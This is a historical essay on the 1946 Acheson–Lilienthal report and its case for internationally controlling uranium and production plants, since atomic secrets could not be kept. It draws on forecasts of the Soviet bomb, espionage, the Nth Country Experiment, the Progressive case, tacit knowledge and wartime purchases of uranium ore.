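# The Acheson–Lilienthal argument: controlling weapons materials when secrets cannot be kept

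## The 1946 report and its argument

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, is a proposal that five consultants wrote for the US State Department in early 1946. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that knowledge of the atomic bomb would spread whatever the United States did, so safety would have to come from controlling uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material. They wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own or lease the world's useful uranium deposits and to run all such plants itself. Governments never adopted the plan. The United States took an amended version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but by early 1947 it had no prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

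### A monopoly and a commission without a proposal

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State that made the explosive material, the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico that designed the weapons, and several thousand people with practical experience of the work. Britain and Canada, its wartime partners, shared some of the theory, some access to raw materials and a little practical know-how. Informed estimates of how long the American lead would last varied, but Barnard and colleagues reported general agreement that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

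President Truman had already committed the country to seeking international control. On 15 November 1945, he stood with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, and read reporters a joint statement that became known as the Agreed Declaration. It begins by stating that science had given mankind a new means of destruction, that "there can be no adequate military defense" against it, and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it (Truman Library 1945). The three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. They withheld the details of industrial production until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed, because producing atomic energy for industry and for bombs required largely the same methods. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission to work out what the safeguards should be.

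The Soviet Union accepted the idea at a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow that December, on condition that in matters affecting security the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 with its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, which passed by 47 votes to none. The commission was to consist of the states on the Security Council plus Canada. Its four tasks came almost word for word from the Agreed Declaration: to spread basic science, to keep atomic energy to peaceful uses, to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, and to protect states that complied against states that cheated. The commission had no plan for doing any of this, and Washington expected the other members to look to the American delegate for one.

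James F. Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had appointed a committee on 7 January to prepare for that moment. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James B. Conant, who had run much of the government's wartime research; Major General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb; and John J. McCloy, until recently Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes had asked them to study controls and safeguards. At their first meeting they decided that it made no sense to study safeguards separately from a plan, and on 23 January they asked a board of consultants who could work nearly full time to produce one.

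David E. Lilienthal, the board's chairman, also chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester I. Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles A. Thomas was a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry A. Winne was General Electric's vice president for engineering policy. The fifth member, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, calls Oppenheimer the primary author, and the Department of Energy credits him with leading the board to the idea of the Authority. The other four members, all managers of utilities or industrial firms, probably liked the idea because the Authority would mine, build, hire and sell, and would police largely as a by-product of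 running the business.

The consultants worked for a little over seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and, by their own account, had unlimited access to the facts. They had expected to list some alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend nothing, but they finished in unanimous agreement on the essentials of a plan. Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with them and sent the final version to Byrnes on 17 March as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". The State Department published it as a basis for public discussion, without endorsing it as policy. The consultants had left out some facts for security reasons, although the report ends by looking forward to a world without atomic secrets.

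### The physics the plan depends on

Every atom has a nucleus at its centre. The nuclei of a few very heavy elements can split when a neutron, a small uncharged particle, strikes them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of them do, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. The Department of Energy explains in its history of the Manhattan Project that a controlled chain reaction produces heat and power, while an unchecked one could cause a huge explosion. A reactor, which the consultants often called a "pile", is a machine for running a controlled chain reaction.

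Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and it is laborious because the two isotopes differ in weight by only about one per cent. In the method that the United States first used on a large scale, operators pumped a uranium gas through hundreds of stages of porous barriers, which took an enormous amount of electricity. According to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), nearly all commercial reactors now run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Uranium enriched above 20% counts as highly enriched and is used mainly in naval reactors, some research reactors and weapons.

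Uranium-238 offers another route to a bomb. In a reactor it can capture a neutron and turn, through intermediate steps, into plutonium-239, which according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Depleted Uranium* behaves very much like uranium-235. A separation plant then extracts the plutonium. So a state that wants fissile material (the consultants wrote "fissionable"), which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, needs uranium and either an enrichment plant or a reactor with a separation plant.

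A reactor that generates electricity from ordinary uranium also produces plutonium, so the consultants put little faith in a treaty that simply outlawed the bomb. They wrote that peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and a government that had promised to do only peaceful work would be most of the way to a weapon.

### Five premises

Barnard and colleagues' argument can be divided into five premises, though they did not number them. Keeping the premises separate is useful because the same five come up again below for chemical and biological weapons, where they may not all hold.

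1. Knowledge of the bomb will spread, and neither secrecy nor military defence gives protection. The consultants took this from the Agreed Declaration and restated it: "neither countermeasures nor the maintenance of secrecy" offered an adequate prospect of defence. They expected the monopoly to end because competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings, because the industry behind the bomb was the same industry that countries build to raise their standard of living, and because the military value of atomic energy gave other governments an overwhelming incentive. They called the point controversial and reported the contrary view, that nobody else could reproduce so large a body of American experience. But they thought the secrets themselves were worth fairly little. Handing over all the theory might save a rival a year or so, or might save no time at all, and the rival would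 still face "a major program, surely lasting many years".

2. One raw material is indispensable, and it occurs in limited places. In the consultants' words, "uranium is indispensable in the production of fissionable material" on any scale that matters for explosives or power. Had it been possible to get atomic energy from clay or iron, as one high official had reportedly predicted, control would have been vastly harder. Small amounts of uranium are common enough in the earth's crust, but the geologists whom the board consulted believed that rich deposits form only under special conditions, so that the areas to survey and control would be fairly few. The board claimed no permanence for this. It wanted arrangements that would stay valid for the next decade or two, and that could take in other materials if science ever made them dangerous. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes,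 connects the point directly to the failure of secrecy: without uranium, "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb".

3. Dangerous activities can be told from safe ones. The consultants thought it lucky that "a dividing line can be drawn" between the two. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material in sufficient quality and quantity, and making the weapon. That put uranium mining, enrichment, the reactors and plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives on the dangerous side. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science were safe, and so were small research reactors. Some power reactors could be safe too, under light supervision, provided that they ran on fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The line, the consultants warned, "will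 not stay fixed", and somebody with real technical knowledge would have to keep redrawing it.

4. If an international body owns the dangerous activities, anyone else's are illegal in themselves and easier to spot. This was the board's most original step. Under an ordinary ban, a nation could mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor for peaceful reasons, and inspectors would have to establish what it really meant to do with the product. Under the Authority's monopoly they would not have to ask, since "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The opening of a uranium mine by anyone but the Authority would be a danger signal in itself, with no need to wait and see where the ore went. Finding an operation that should not exist at all, the consultants reasoned, is far easier than catching a lawful operation in unlawful use.

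5. A secret programme, from mine to bomb, is too large to hide. The consultants accepted that a determined government could camouflage any one site or put it somewhere remote. But such a government would need many separate and difficult undertakings, several of them unusual enough to attract notice, and "the fact of this effort should be impossible to hide". They were less confident in an earlier chapter, where they conceded that even a vast effort might be concealed and said only that measures could reduce the danger. Their claim also covers only programmes big enough to pose a threat or to tempt a government into cheating. By that they seem to have meant a usable stock of weapons, and they left open how easily a state might hide the making of one or two bombs.

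If the United States had been able to keep its secrets, or to defend its cities against atomic attack, it would have had much less need of a plan. The other premises concern whether a plan could work. If uranium were as common as clay, the Authority could not practically own it. Without a usable line between dangerous and safe work, the Authority would have to either take over all of nuclear science and medicine or leave nations with the means to make a bomb. A legal monopoly makes an unauthorised mine suspicious only once somebody has noticed it, so the argument also depends on a weapons programme being large enough to notice. By the consultants' own reasoning, absolute control of uranium would have been enough to control raw materials. But they allowed for some uranium escaping control, so they proposed to control thorium as well, a slightly more abundant metal that anyone with a fair amount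 of uranium can turn into bomb material.

### What the plan promised

The consultants required any plan to give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act, alone or together, and they promised that their own plan would do so.

The hardest case was open seizure, in which a government takes over the Authority's plants on its own soil. The board did not think anyone could prevent this by force, and expected a United Nations guard to be "little more than a token". It proposed instead to distribute plants and stockpiles among the nations according to a strategic balance, so that a government that seized the facilities in its territory would know that its rivals had similar ones in theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, as far as practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that under these conditions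 "a year or more would be required after seizure" before the offender had enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. It estimated that a nation that diverted the fuel of a single licensed power reactor would need about two or three years to produce a small number of weapons.

That falls well short of a guarantee that nobody would ever make a bomb. The consultants acknowledged that any system of safeguards involved some risk, but argued that it should be compared with the risk of a world of national atomic arsenals. Truman, Attlee and King had already declared in November that no safeguards could by themselves stop "a nation bent on aggression".

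A warning is useful only if somebody responds to it, and the consultants said less about how to respond. According to the Department of Energy, they avoided the subject of enforcement because they did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. The most concrete response they described was rearmament. If the plan broke down after coming fully into force, the danger signals would give the United States time to take over the facilities within its reach and "to prepare for atomic warfare".

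## Whether atomic secrets could be kept

The United States had atomic secrets in 1946, and Barnard and colleagues proposed that it eventually disclose nearly all of them. They tried to work out how much the secrets would help a rival, because the harm from disclosure depended on this.

### Disclosure in stages

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Knowledge ranged from theory, which people can pass on in a conversation or a formula, to know-how, which they acquire only by doing the work. Theory would help a rival rule out approaches that fail, fix features of the design earlier, and run several steps of the programme in parallel. The consultants could only estimate loosely that this might save "a year or so", or nothing, because they had no information about what a rival already knew and planned.

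Acheson's committee was a little more definite in its covering letter. It estimated that the first batch of disclosures might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years. But it seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build one that quickly, and thought the disclosures would not appreciably speed up a slower programme.

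The letter described four stages of disclosure. Members of the UN commission and the legislatures voting on a treaty would first learn enough to judge whether the plan could work. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when governments set it up, and the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. It would learn how to build a bomb last, when it took over research on explosives. The consultants had classed that research as dangerous, which put it off limits to nations. They wanted the Authority to do it so that it would stay "the best informed agency" and be the first to know if some new material became a threat.

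The Acheson–Lilienthal report also compared the opening disclosures with an existing list. In December 1945, a committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of all the major project laboratories, had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets into three classes: release now, release eventually, and keep unless international control arrives. Everything the UN commission needed was already public, in the first class, or among roughly a third of the items in the second. The first stage would therefore reveal nothing that the committee had put in the third class. This check was not fully independent, because Oppenheimer sat on both the committee and the board that wrote the report.

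If the plan failed partway through, the United States would still have its bombs, plants and stockpiles. The consultants expected the American advantage to depend on these "material things", and less and less on other countries' ignorance.

### How long the monopoly would last

Scientists inside the project had reached the same view before the first bomb test. In June 1945 seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a paper for the committee advising the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called it "foolish to hope" that secrecy could protect the country for more than a few years. The British already knew as much as the Americans apart from some engineering processes, and the French could quickly catch up on the basic science. Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. In peacetime, the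 project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on closely related problems. The paper was just as doubtful about cornering the world's uranium, which counts against the consultants' second premise.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, most of those at the 31 May 1945 meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised the War Secretary, wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being but conceded that secrecy would not last long. The next day, four industrialists whose firms had built the plants persuaded the committee that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production. But Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes a DuPont official who told Groves that the Soviets, even with exact blueprints, would not "live long enough to build one of these things", and Truman thought they would never build one.

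The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected many of the forecasts of a Soviet bomb:

| Forecaster | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start, eight to ten to draw even |
| Groves | September to November 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace; then five to twenty; then fifteen to twenty |
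| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | At least four years, and possibly not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Franck committee's forecast came closest to that date if "overcoming the head start" meant building a first bomb, but the committee did not make this clear. Gordin finds most of the forecasts similarly vague. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a test or a stockpile, and people kept saying "five years" as the years passed.

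Groves was the best informed of the forecasters, but his forecast was among the least accurate. He too relied little on secrecy and mostly on the weakness of Soviet industry. In 1948 he wrote that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade to build a bomb even if Washington had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, because the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. That error is more worrying for the plan than a mistake about physics would have been, since a government that wants a bomb badly enough may make sacrifices that outsiders think too great.

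### Congress chooses secrecy

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while diplomats at the United Nations were still discussing international control. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information is called "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Act made death the maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States. It also barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. David Lilienthal was the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had to enforce these rules.

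The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 affected Britain first, cutting off British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos from their American sources. Britain went ahead by itself and tested a bomb in October 1952.

### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet case is the best test of what secrets are worth, because Moscow obtained so many of them, and of whether the science was already worldwide. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in Leningrad were working out the conditions for a chain reaction. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet programme, points out that their calculations and the secret memorandum that led to the British bomb project were both based on one openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls at Birmingham.

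The Soviet Union also had intelligence from spies. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow the British report that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a sketch of the American plutonium bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Even then, the Soviet project remained small-scale laboratory work. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

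According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history, Soviet scientists could probably have produced a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. Espionage therefore saved the Soviet Union two or three years. That is more than the consultants' "year or so", but Fuchs handed over the bomb's design, which they had meant to withhold until the final stage. The stolen information helped in much the way they had expected. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, wrote that it let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. He could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and they did the physics themselves.

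Like all such estimates, two or three years is a rough figure, because it describes a history that never happened. It also leaves out the secret of whether a bomb would work at all. Franck and colleagues saw the value of this secret before anyone else could know the answer. They argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, rivals should have to enter it without knowing this. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everyone that a bomb would work.

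### The later nuclear states

France followed the Soviet Union and Britain, testing a bomb in 1960, and China tested one in 1964. Israel is generally thought to have had a weapon by the late 1960s, though it has never announced one. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990. Pakistan tested in 1998, though it had probably had the ability for a decade or more, and North Korea tested in 2006. Counting the United States, that makes ten countries in about sixty years, far fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s.

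Secrecy is unlikely to be the reason that many capable countries never built a bomb. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as possible bomb-makers, and none of the three built one. Germany and Japan have had the necessary physicists for decades without building a bomb. Some mixture of politics, alliances, treaties and trouble getting fissile material held such countries back, and the mixture differs from case to case.

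### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next one to get nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far such a country could get without access to secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains government records, has published the project records that the Energy Department is willing to release.

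Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They were to design a bomb that, in small numbers, would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information, and they communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a facial expression could give something away. They held security clearances because, under the Atomic Energy Act, their design would be secret as soon as they produced it.

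The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took three. The group chose a plutonium bomb over a uranium design that it could have finished much sooner, partly because the plutonium design was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", a judgement of what it would have done. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but not for an aeroplane or a truck.

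Three capable people with a library worked out a credible bomb design. They credited their success partly to knowing that a bomb was possible and partly to the large literature published since 1945, neither of which the wartime scientists had.

The experiment's conditions favored the physicists, however. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American doctorates in the field. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, where they noted possible security leaks. Nobody built the device, and the reviewers have blacked out most of the technical content, so outsiders have to rely on Livermore's judgment of the design's quality.

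The group also did not have to produce any plutonium. An appendix on costs calls this "the major expense" of the weapon and estimates about $60 million for the reactor and processing plants, plus some $10 million a year in running costs and a staff of several hundred. The group's own work required salaries for three physicists. Half a century later, the National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation.

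### The Progressive case

The born-classified rule came before a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data regardless of where Morland had found it.

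In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, granted an injunction, which is very rare in American press law. Warren thought the article might let a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, which covered much of the same ground. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-classified rule is constitutional.

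The case shows that secrecy works poorly against people who can assemble public facts, and that a lawsuit can draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous such disclosures are. All five countries that had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979 had done so before Morland began writing. The Livermore physicists thought their fission design needed no test, but they had seen "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

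### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Everything so far concerns knowledge that people can write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called the rest tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". It is what the consultants meant by know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons and can be lost when the people who have it die. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they said, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to do much of the inventing again.

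If the sociologists are right, the first premise needs a large qualification, because the ability to use scientific principles spreads more slowly than the principles themselves. There is good historical support for this. According to a summary of the sociologists' work in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled that fellow physicist Eugene Wigner advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

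Dennis gives further cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. The Soviets had Fuchs's documents but still had to reinvent American processes, which took about as long as the Manhattan Project had. Livermore opened in 1952 with full access to what Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests fizzled, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. If press reports are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint in 1982, together with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, but this did little to speed up Pakistan's own programme. Dennis estimates that about 50 Americans had a master designer's judgement at the height of the Cold War, each with some ten years of training.

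Livermore's failures in the 1950s seem inconsistent with its success in the 1960s, when three beginners produced a sound design from public sources. The results differ partly because the 1950s group had to make a weapon explode, while the beginners only had to design one. The earlier group also chose a harder task, since it wanted weapons unlike those of Los Alamos and tried unfamiliar materials and methods. A cautious newcomer therefore probably needs less tacit knowledge than the failed tests suggest, but more than the paper design does.

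The political scientist Jacques Hymans explains the success or failure of weapons programmes mainly by how they are managed. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans found that all seven countries that set up dedicated programmes before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans blames rulers who bully their scientists, demand quick results and promote for loyalty, which ruins the professional culture that a long technical project depends on.

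These numbers are small, and other things changed around 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year, supplier countries began to restrict exports, and the later starters were mostly poorer. But Hymans' comparison is evidence against secrecy as the explanation, because programmes got slower even though far more about nuclear physics and engineering was public in 1990 than in 1950.

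Barnard and colleagues could have accepted nearly all of this. They had described experience and know-how as a great part of American superiority, and had expected that even a rival with all the theory would need many years. They would have answered that the delay is only temporary. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the United States, which took about three and a half years, but nine others have built one. Dennis, who takes tacit knowledge very seriously, calls its absence a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and cites North Korea as a state that proved hard to stop.

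Tacit knowledge can also lose its value as tools improve. Dennis writes that a standard method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone could learn to run. Some governments try to acquire tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it. Dennis cites reports that Iran hired a former Soviet weapons scientist for this purpose.

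### What secrecy can buy

Holloway's dating implies that the United States would have kept its monopoly for another two or three years if the American project had leaked nothing. Secrecy may delay a weaker country for longer, but its effect there is hard to separate from those of bad management and a lack of material. Secrecy is also more effective for details of design and manufacture than for principles, because a competent physicist can rediscover a principle, while knowing the details saves a programme years of trial and error. The National Security Archive, which spends much of its time fighting government secrecy, says it is "difficult to find fault" with special protection for weapons design.

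Keeping basic theory secret is harder to justify. The scientists who sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets in 1945 wanted critical parts of the theory released eventually, even without a treaty, for the sake of long-term American security. The consultants understood their reason to be that continued secrecy would hold back American science. The 1946 Act shut out Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, but Britain had its own within about six years.

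The value of the years gained also depends on what a government does with them. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States built up its stock of bombs, and the negotiators at the United Nations reached no agreement. The consultants had wanted the Authority to use the time first to find the world's uranium and take control of it, before it ran a reactor or learned how a bomb was made.

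## Uranium as the material to control

The consultants wanted the Authority to begin with uranium because no government can get it from published research or espionage. A country with every American blueprint would still have to mine, buy or seize the ore.

### Why the problem had boundaries

In "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries", the physics chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants narrowed the search for dangerous materials from every element in nature to one metal, uranium.

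Physicists can make any nucleus react in a laboratory, but as far as anyone knew in 1946, only the lightest and heaviest nuclei had ever released energy on a large scale. Light nuclei release energy when they combine, as hydrogen does in the sun. That takes temperatures of many millions of degrees, and the sun's enormous gravity holds the hot matter together. The consultants saw no way to do this on earth in the foreseeable future, and thought people might never manage it. That left the heaviest nuclei, which release energy when they split.

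Physicists knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus that would split, and the consultants expected the list to grow. But a bomb or a reactor also needs each split to cause another. Whether the reaction continues depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9, a hundred splits lead to ninety, then to eighty-one, and the reaction dies out. It sustains itself when *k* is 1 and grows when *k* is larger. Few materials can reach 1, because only nuclei with the largest electric charge split readily enough when a neutron strikes them. Of these materials, only uranium occurs in nature in any quantity, and the consultants did not expect further discoveries to change this.

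The plan also covered thorium as a precaution. Thorium splits fairly easily too, but it cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself or with any natural material except uranium. Every route from thorium to a bomb, by way of uranium-233, therefore started with uranium. The two metals occur together in some deposits, which made it convenient to control both.

The last step was the geological claim that rich ore occurs in few places compared with oil. The consultants expected prospectors to find many new deposits, and concluded only that the areas to survey and control would be "relatively limited".

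The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said that if atomic energy could soon come from "clay or iron or some other common material" rather than uranium, protecting the world against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult".

The argument depends on the fact that every bomb-maker needed uranium and hardly anyone else did. If bomb-makers could use clay instead, the Authority could not own every clay pit, and a new pit would alarm nobody, because people dig clay to make bricks. Governments would have to inspect what each country did with its clay, which the consultants thought unworkable, or keep the method secret, which they thought impossible for long. Attempts to extend the argument to biological weapons therefore start by looking for an equivalent of uranium.

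Controlling materials instead of secrets could work only if uranium was both indispensable and scarce. Physicists could determine whether it was indispensable, but in 1946 it was much harder to know whether it was scarce, because hardly anyone had looked for it.

### What the Authority would do with ore

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s plan, the Authority's first purpose was to control the world's uranium and thorium completely. It would own or lease the useful deposits, do all the mining, run the refineries that turn ore into metal or salts, and keep the stocks. It would also sell by-products such as radium and vanadium, and supply the small amounts of uranium and thorium that existing industries used. *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a short history from the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling the mines.

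The Authority's geologists would survey the world continuously. They would need access to various countries, but the consultants thought the known geology might limit this need from the start, and hoped it would shrink further as the geologists ruled out areas. The geologists would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge justified it. They would also look for ways to extract uranium from very low-grade material, but every improvement in extraction would add to the places the Authority had to watch.

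Surveying and mining were also meant to help police the ore supply. An organisation that knew the geology better than any government would know where to look for a secret mine, and any mine it did not run would be illegal. The Authority might even leave some deposits in the ground because it could not easily audit their ore. The consultants planned systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials. They hoped that thorough control of ore and its fissile products would make elaborate inspection unnecessary elsewhere, so if control of the ore had failed, the plan would have depended far more on its other safeguards.

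The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left some hard questions open, including how to compensate owners, which mines to run when the world needed only some of them, and how to stop stocks from building up in one country. It treated these questions as having practical answers.

### No substitute for uranium

In April 1950 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission about the United Nations control plan, which had grown out of the 1946 proposals. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, and the United States was trying to build a hydrogen bomb. In *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Pike)*, Sumner Pike replied that the Commission and its scientific advisers knew of no discovery suggesting that anyone could release atomic energy on a large scale from raw materials other than uranium or thorium.

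The hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by combining light nuclei, which the consultants had thought impossible on earth for the foreseeable future. Pike wrote that no hydrogen bomb seemed possible unless an ordinary atomic explosion set it off, using plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233, so the argument for controlling uranium still seemed to hold. If hydrogen alone had been enough, the raw material for a bomb would have been water, which is even more common than clay. Pike also expected the weapon to need tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that the United States made in reactors, and advised that a control plan treat tritium as dangerous.

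The consultants' forecast about light nuclei held for less than seven years, until the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Their conclusion about uranium remained valid, because a hydrogen bomb still needed a fission bomb inside it to set it off.

Pike reported one possible threat to uranium's special position. American engineers were working on a way to generate neutrons electrically, without a reactor. If it worked on a large scale, a country could turn thorium into uranium-233 without using any natural uranium, and thorium would need controls as strict as uranium's. Pike could not predict whether the method would succeed, and did not expect it to for a few years. Even if it did, the Authority would only have had two essential metals to control, and the plan already covered both.

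Nuclear fission power of any kind is still impossible without uranium, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2024* (2025).

Elsewhere in the letter, Pike wrote that the control plan would be hard to put into operation because the United States had accumulated large stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium since 1945 and the Soviet Union now had the bomb. A monopoly of uranium mines would not control the bomb material that governments already had.

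### Buying up the world's ore

The United States and Britain had begun trying to corner the world's uranium during the war. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mining rights. Groves also ran a secret survey of uranium deposits in more than fifty countries. According to the Nuclear Museum, officials moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

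The Trust's most important supplier was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which the National Park Service describes as one of the purest uranium deposits in the world. In 1944 the Belgian government agreed to a contract for about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*. About two-thirds of the uranium the Manhattan Project acquired by the end of 1946 came from the Congo, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

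Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a secret letter of 3 December, set out how much the Trust's countries controlled:

| Supply | Share of the Trust's countries | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | Not stated |
| Large deposits of lower grade, ready for early development | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
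| Large low-grade deposits, ten years or more ahead, if cost is no object | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |
| Thorium | About 65%, in India and Brazil | Not stated |

The 97% share fell steeply for poorer grades of ore, so how long the monopoly would last depended on how poor an ore a rival was willing to use. Groves thought Soviet ore would probably stay out of reach unless the Soviet government completely disregarded the cost. He also warned that the Trust had no chance of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium.

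The Trust answered to the Combined Policy Committee, a body of American, British and Canadian officials. Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records the discussion of Groves's letter. Groves said there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and someone pointed out that using the low-grade deposits there would take a revolution in extraction technique. The Trust meant to exhaust the Congo deposits within about ten years and was trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium. Mining of thorium-bearing sands in Travancore, a state in southern India, had stopped during British negotiations with the state.

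The committee then reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits, at least until governments could reach a wider arrangement. Byrnes chaired the meeting, and Bush and Groves attended. A month later Byrnes appointed both men to Acheson's committee. The Authority's monopoly of ore looks much like what the Trust was already attempting, except that all nations would share ownership.

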